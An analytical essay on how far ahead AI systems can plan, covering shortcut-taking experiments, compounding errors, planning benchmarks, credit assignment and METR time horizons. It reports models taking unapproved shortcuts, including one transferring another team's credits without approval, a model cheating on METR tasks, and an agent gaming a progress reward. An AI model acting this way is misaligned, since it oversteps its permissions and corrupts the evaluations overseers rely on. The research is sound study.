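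The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of cumulative reward either, because Alparslan and colleagues had no version that received the same reinforcement learning with only immediate reward. Acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown also does little to help a model answer a mathematics question correctly, so even a model that is strongly sensitive to instrumental value might not show it in these tasks.

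Dung has since helped to measure what language models do when they can act. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave ten models seven office-like tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, the model had to keep a cloud service from slowing down for lack of funds. It could reduce the service's use, request more time, or take credits from another team without approval. Across all versions of the tasks, the models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%). Two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of those runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 accounted for none.

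The researchers changed one feature of the tasks at a time to see what made shortcuts more common:

| Change | Effect on the shortcut rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Block the official procedure | +15.7 |
| Permit the shortcut | +6.2 |
| Make the rules vague | +4.8 |
| Describe success as critical | 0.0 |
| Make a permitted shortcut useless | −7.6 |

The last change is the most informative about instrumental value. The models were allowed to take the shortcut in both versions, but they almost stopped taking it when it no longer helped with the task, which suggests that usefulness explains much of the behaviour. The rats similarly pressed a lever less once they disliked the pellets. Blocking the official procedure had a larger effect, but it also made the shortcut the only way to succeed. When this happened in the funding task, GLM-5.1 transferred 500 credits, while GPT-5.5 reported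 the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues varied the tasks, not the training. A model could have learned from cumulative reward, from text about resourceful employees, or from both to use helpful shortcuts. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could train two copies of one model on long tasks with the same rewards, but let later rewards affect earlier steps in only one copy, as in the MONA experiments. The experimenter could then give both copies tasks with useful and useless shortcuts. This would take many runs, because the models took shortcuts in only 17.6% of runs when the official procedure was blocked. If myopic training halved that rate, the experimenter would need about 230 independent runs of each copy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

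## How long a chain of decisions can current systems manage?

Dung gives a system a higher score for planning the further ahead it can plan. Finishing a long task unaided, such as a day's work, is an imperfect measure of this because it also requires other abilities. In a version of the coin-and-key world with ten keys to collect in the right order, for example, the system has to find that order, then carry out every step without losing its place or dropping a key. If nobody tells it the rules, it also has to learn from a reward that comes long after the choices that mattered. A system can have some of these abilities without the others. A classical planner finds long plans but doesn't learn, and a clumsy robot may drop a key even when its plan is perfect.

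### Small errors over many steps

If a system gets each step right with probability p, and an error on one step has no effect on the others, it gets t steps in a row right with probability pᵗ. The longest chain it completes at least half the time is ln 0.5 / ln p steps, rounded down.

| Reliability per step | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps | Longest chain with at least 50% success |
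|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | Practically 0 | 6 steps |
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | 68 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 692 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) points out that this arithmetic, usually cited as bad news for long tasks, also means that a small gain in accuracy per step can greatly lengthen the chain a system can manage. An improvement from 99% to 99.5% would hardly show on a test of short questions, but it doubles the longest chain from 68 steps to 138.

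To measure execution alone, Sinha and colleagues gave language models a list of common five-letter words with a number beside each. In every turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The researchers therefore supplied the plan (which word to look up next) and the knowledge (the list). Nearly all the models in their first experiment got the first sum right almost every time. But even the best of them, with 32 billion parameters, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to produce that result, much higher than the model's error rate on the first turn.

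To find out why the models became less accurate as they went on, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns that a model could see. Even when the record contained no mistakes, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which suggests that the length of the text causes some of the decline. When the researchers put more wrong sums into the record, accuracy at turn 100 fell further. They propose that training on next-token prediction teaches a model to continue the pattern of a text, so a series of wrong sums makes another wrong sum more likely. Larger models had the same problem.

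Models that write out their reasoning before they answer mostly didn't. They could also handle far more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps when it had to answer directly, while R1, the version that reasons first, managed over 100. Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432 and GPT-5 over 2,100. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean about one mistake every 3,000 steps. All of these models came out in 2025 or earlier.

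Sinha and colleagues were partly responding to a claim that reasoning models only appear to think, since they fail when a puzzle gets longer. They reply that the models start such puzzles correctly and continue for many steps, so they must know the plan and go wrong in carrying it out. The reply seems fair, but it doesn't help show that the models can plan, because adding 2,100 numbers involves no choice that depends on a later one.

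### Mistakes that spread and mistakes that get fixed

The formula pᵗ can greatly overestimate or underestimate how often a system completes a task. Suppose a system misreads its instructions in one run out of 100 and gets every step of that run wrong, but makes no mistakes in the other runs. Its average reliability is 99% per step, and it completes 99% of its tasks regardless of length. If its errors were independent, it would complete only 37% of 100-step tasks.

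Repairing mistakes matters even more. A system that makes a mistake on 1% of steps, but detects and fixes nine out of ten of them, is in effect 99.9% reliable per step. Its longest chain rises from 68 steps to 692, although it makes mistakes just as often as before. An agent that repairs programs can run its tests after each change and try again if they fail. In other environments, some mistakes can't be undone. Dropping the key ends the episode in the coin-and-key world, and one wrong push can make a level of Sokoban unsolvable. A system might therefore do very well on long programming tasks because it recovers from poor choices, but do badly on a shorter task where it has to get the first choice right.

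### Finding a plan

Researchers have often tested language models on the kind of problem classical planners solve. The model gets the same description of the actions as a planner would, and has to produce a list of actions that reaches the goal. PlanBench, a common test set, includes Blocksworld problems, in which the model has to rearrange stacks of blocks. Each of these problems has at most five blocks and needs at most 16 steps. Several studies concluded from tests like these that language models couldn't plan. Earlier models failed almost completely when the names of the objects and actions were disguised, which suggested that they had been relying on familiar words.

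That conclusion is now out of date. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, wrote 360 new problems in eight domains, such as Blocksworld, Sokoban and delivering goods by truck. Some were much harder than those in PlanBench, with up to 477 blocks and plans of over 1,000 steps. The models couldn't use tools, and a separate program checked every plan. For comparison, the researchers gave three classical planners 30 minutes per problem. They also ran a second version of the problems with random strings in place of all the names, a change that makes no difference to a classical planner.

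| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model from 2026, solved more of the ordinary problems than any of the planners. In four of the eight disguised domains, its written reasoning showed that it had recognised the original, for example by working out that a grid with things to push must be Sokoban. But the disguise led it to solve seven fewer problems in those four domains and seven fewer in the other four, so recognition doesn't seem to explain its success.

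Results differ greatly between domains, which the total does not show. Corrêa and colleagues note that language models do especially well where a solution repeats the same pattern of actions, as in the Childsnack and Spanner domains. In the other six domains, Gemini solved 156 problems and Scorpion Maidu 181. In Blocksworld, Gemini often unstacked every block and then built the goal from scratch. This always works and can produce a plan of several hundred steps, but it requires little thought about how one move affects a later one. The length of a plan is therefore a poor guide to how far ahead the system had to look. Finding the *shortest* plan requires looking further ahead, because the system must keep any stack that is already right and work out which moves can serve two purposes. Classical planners are still much better at this. They also use far less computation, since they run on a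 single processor core and typically finish within seconds.

*Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (2026) reports that disguised names still sharply reduced the success of some reasoning models, though it didn't test the strongest ones. In one set of problems, OpenAI's o4-mini succeeded 60% of the time with the changed names, and 98% of the time after the researchers asked it to translate them back into ordinary words. The model evidently could find these plans, but the strange names made that harder.

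Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's improvement over GPT-4.1 probably came from training specifically on problems that require reasoning. If that training rewarded correct final answers, as reinforcement learning for reasoning generally does, the result would fit Dung's view that cumulative reward leads to planning. But the two models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to settle the matter.

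### Learning from a late result

All of these problems come with their rules. More data may not be enough for a system that has to discover which early choices matter. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) studied *offline* reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from a fixed collection of records instead of by acting. Even with collections up to 1,000 times larger than usual, many existing methods stopped improving well short of the best possible performance. The paper attributes this mainly to the length of the horizon, and finds that methods which shorten it helped considerably on difficult tasks. SHARSA, a simple method of this kind, performed best of those compared.

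The bias of learning from other estimates could explain part of this. Suppose that in a chain of 100 steps, each estimate is based on the next one and adds 0.1 of upward error. Without discounting, the estimate for the first step would be 10 too high, which is as much as the box is worth. If each update covered ten steps, the chain would have only ten links, and the estimate for the first step would be 1 too high.

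Shortening the horizon can also remove information the system needs. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that if training considers only segments of a fixed length, the best policy and a worse one can become impossible to tell apart, even with unlimited data. In the coin-and-key world, for example, records cut into single steps would always make the coin look better than the key. Updating over ten steps at a time reduces the number of links without this loss, as long as each update still includes an estimate of later reward, including the reward at the end.

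Language model agents face a similar problem when a single reward follows many tool calls. The simplest training method gives every call in a run the same credit, which is the run's reward minus the average for similar runs. Engineers can instead credit individual turns by estimating how each one changed the chance of success. In the following example, an agent successfully repairs a program. It succeeds in half of its runs, so its chance of success starts at 50%.

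| Turn | Chance of success afterwards | Credit for the turn itself | Credit from the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads an irrelevant file | 50% | 0 | +0.5 |
| Installs the missing library | 80% | +0.3 | +0.5 |
| Deletes a settings file | 40% | −0.4 | +0.5 |
| Restores the settings file | 80% | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| Corrects the faulty line | 100% | +0.2 | +0.5 |

Crediting the whole run makes the agent more likely to delete the file, at least until enough failed runs have corrected this. Crediting each turn discourages the deletion immediately. The credits for the turns add up to 0.5, the amount by which this run did better than average, so the agent gains nothing by deleting the file and restoring it. If the engineers rewarded progress without subtracting setbacks, the agent could collect 0.4 each time it deleted and restored the file, much as a chess program might capture pieces instead of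 winning the game.

Estimating the chance of success after each turn is the hard part. One method is to train a value function, which takes little compute to use but may be wrong. Another is to restart the agent many times from the state after each turn and count how often it succeeds. With 20 restarts per turn, a run of 50 turns would need 1,000 more runs. Even then, the typical error in the credit for one turn would be about 0.16 when the chance of success is near 50%, so a turn that raised that chance by 0.1 would be hard to distinguish from a useless one. Many useful early steps probably affect the final result by less than that.

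Both methods also require a way to tell whether the agent succeeded. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem in seconds, but it may take years to find out whether a new line of research was a good choice.

### METR's time horizons

The best-known measure of how long a task AI systems can complete comes from METR, a research organisation that tests them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's method. Skilled people first do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and the researchers record how long each task takes them. A model then tries the same tasks. Finally, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes, a curve is fitted that relates the model's chance of success to the time the tasks took people. The model's *time horizon* is the task length, measured in that human time, at which the curve passes 50%.

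METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) puts the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, tested in March 2026. METR warns that readings above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was using. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks would take a person that long, so one more success would change a model's score on them by 20 percentage points. Estimates below 16 hours are also very uncertain. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) puts Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. She also notes that the times for the longest tasks are more often guessed than measured.

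Cheating also makes a model's time horizon hard to measure. Metavert reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, cheated on some tasks. Its horizon is about 11 hours if METR counts these attempts as failures, 71 hours if it leaves them out, and more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes. METR didn't consider any of these figures reliable.

In November 2026, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found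 none of the tests useful.

The trend in time horizons seems more reliable than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves rose by 28% to 47% when the analysis accounted for people's failed attempts at tasks. If METR's human times were all off by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3.

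Horizons are much shorter for some real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that the length of task agents complete 80% of the time is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for vague or impossible tasks, and about nine minutes at Google. On METR's tasks, the same measure gives about four hours for Mythos Preview. Naam concludes that tests with clear instructions and automatic scoring greatly overstate what AI systems can do in practice. They probably do overstate it, but some of the gap may come from how people measure the time. As Naam acknowledges, an expert in a particular field may need only a tenth as long as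 the generally skilled programmers whose times METR uses. The same job would then count as ten hours on METR's scale and one hour on a company's.

### Hours of work and dependent decisions

A time horizon measures how long a task takes a human, which may have little to do with how many of the task's decisions depend on one another. Proofreading 40 unrelated letters could take a day, though no decision about one letter affects the next. A Sokoban level might take ten minutes and require 20 pushes in the right order. A system that made fewer typos in its code, or had memorized a software library, would have a longer horizon without planning any further ahead.

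METR's own results suggest that a long task isn't simply a long chain of steps. If every task consisted of equally difficult steps with independent errors, and each step took a person the same time, a model's 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* found that it was roughly a fifth. Fitting METR's type of curve to that ratio gives the last column of this table:

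| Length of task | Success with independent errors | Success on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the 50% horizon | 93% | 88% |
| A fifth | 87% | 80% |
| Equal to the horizon | 50% | 50% |
| Five times the horizon | 3% | 20% |
| Ten times the horizon | 0.1% | 12% |

The models therefore fail more short tasks than the chain would predict and complete many more long ones. This is most likely because tasks of the same length vary greatly in difficulty for a model, although repairs would also help models complete the long ones.

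Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He similarly found that tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes hardly get harder for AI systems as they get longer. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

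Time horizons also vary with the type of work. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning. The models of the time were presumably just bad at using screens, since clicking through a website is unlikely to require 40 times as much foresight as writing a program. Success also varied by type of work at OpenAI, where agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running its models.

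### Testing planning by itself

A better test would vary how many decisions depend on one another and keep everything else the same. For example, two versions of the coin-and-key world could each have 20 choices between two options. The first would consist of ten separate puzzles, in which the system chooses a key and then a box. In the second, all 20 choices would form a single puzzle, and each would affect which doors the system could open later. Both versions would take the same number of actions and about the same amount of reading. But checking every possibility would mean considering only 40 sequences in the first version, four for each puzzle, compared with about a million in the second.

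The objects should have invented names, so that the system can't rely on what it has read about keys. The large puzzle should have many plausible routes from both ends, because otherwise the system could work backwards from the reward and never face a difficult choice. The experimenter should confirm that simple rules, such as "choose the option that opens the most doors", don't do better than chance.

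To separate planning from execution, the experimenter could give the solution to some copies of the system. If these copies finished 90% of the large puzzles and the others finished 45%, the copies without the solution were probably finding it about half the time. A simpler method is to ask only for the first choice. The system then can't lose its place at step 15, so any error must come from misjudging where the first choice leads. Guessing would be right half the time, so the test would need around 200 puzzles of each length to have a good chance of distinguishing 60% accuracy from luck. The experimenter could start with puzzles of two choices and lengthen them until accuracy fell to 50%. The result would be a number of dependent decisions, which is closer to what Dung wants to measure than a number of hours.

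A system that can write and run programs might pass the test by writing a search program that solves the puzzle. Someone who cares what the system can get done should count this as success, but it is weak evidence of how far ahead the model itself can look. The experimenter should therefore run the test with and without tools.

The same puzzles could test learning if the experimenter hid the rules and gave a reward only for reaching the end. A system that tried options at random would need about 1,000 attempts on average to solve a puzzle with 10 choices and about a million for one with 20. If the number of attempts a system needed rose much more slowly as the puzzles got longer, it must be learning something useful from its failed attempts.
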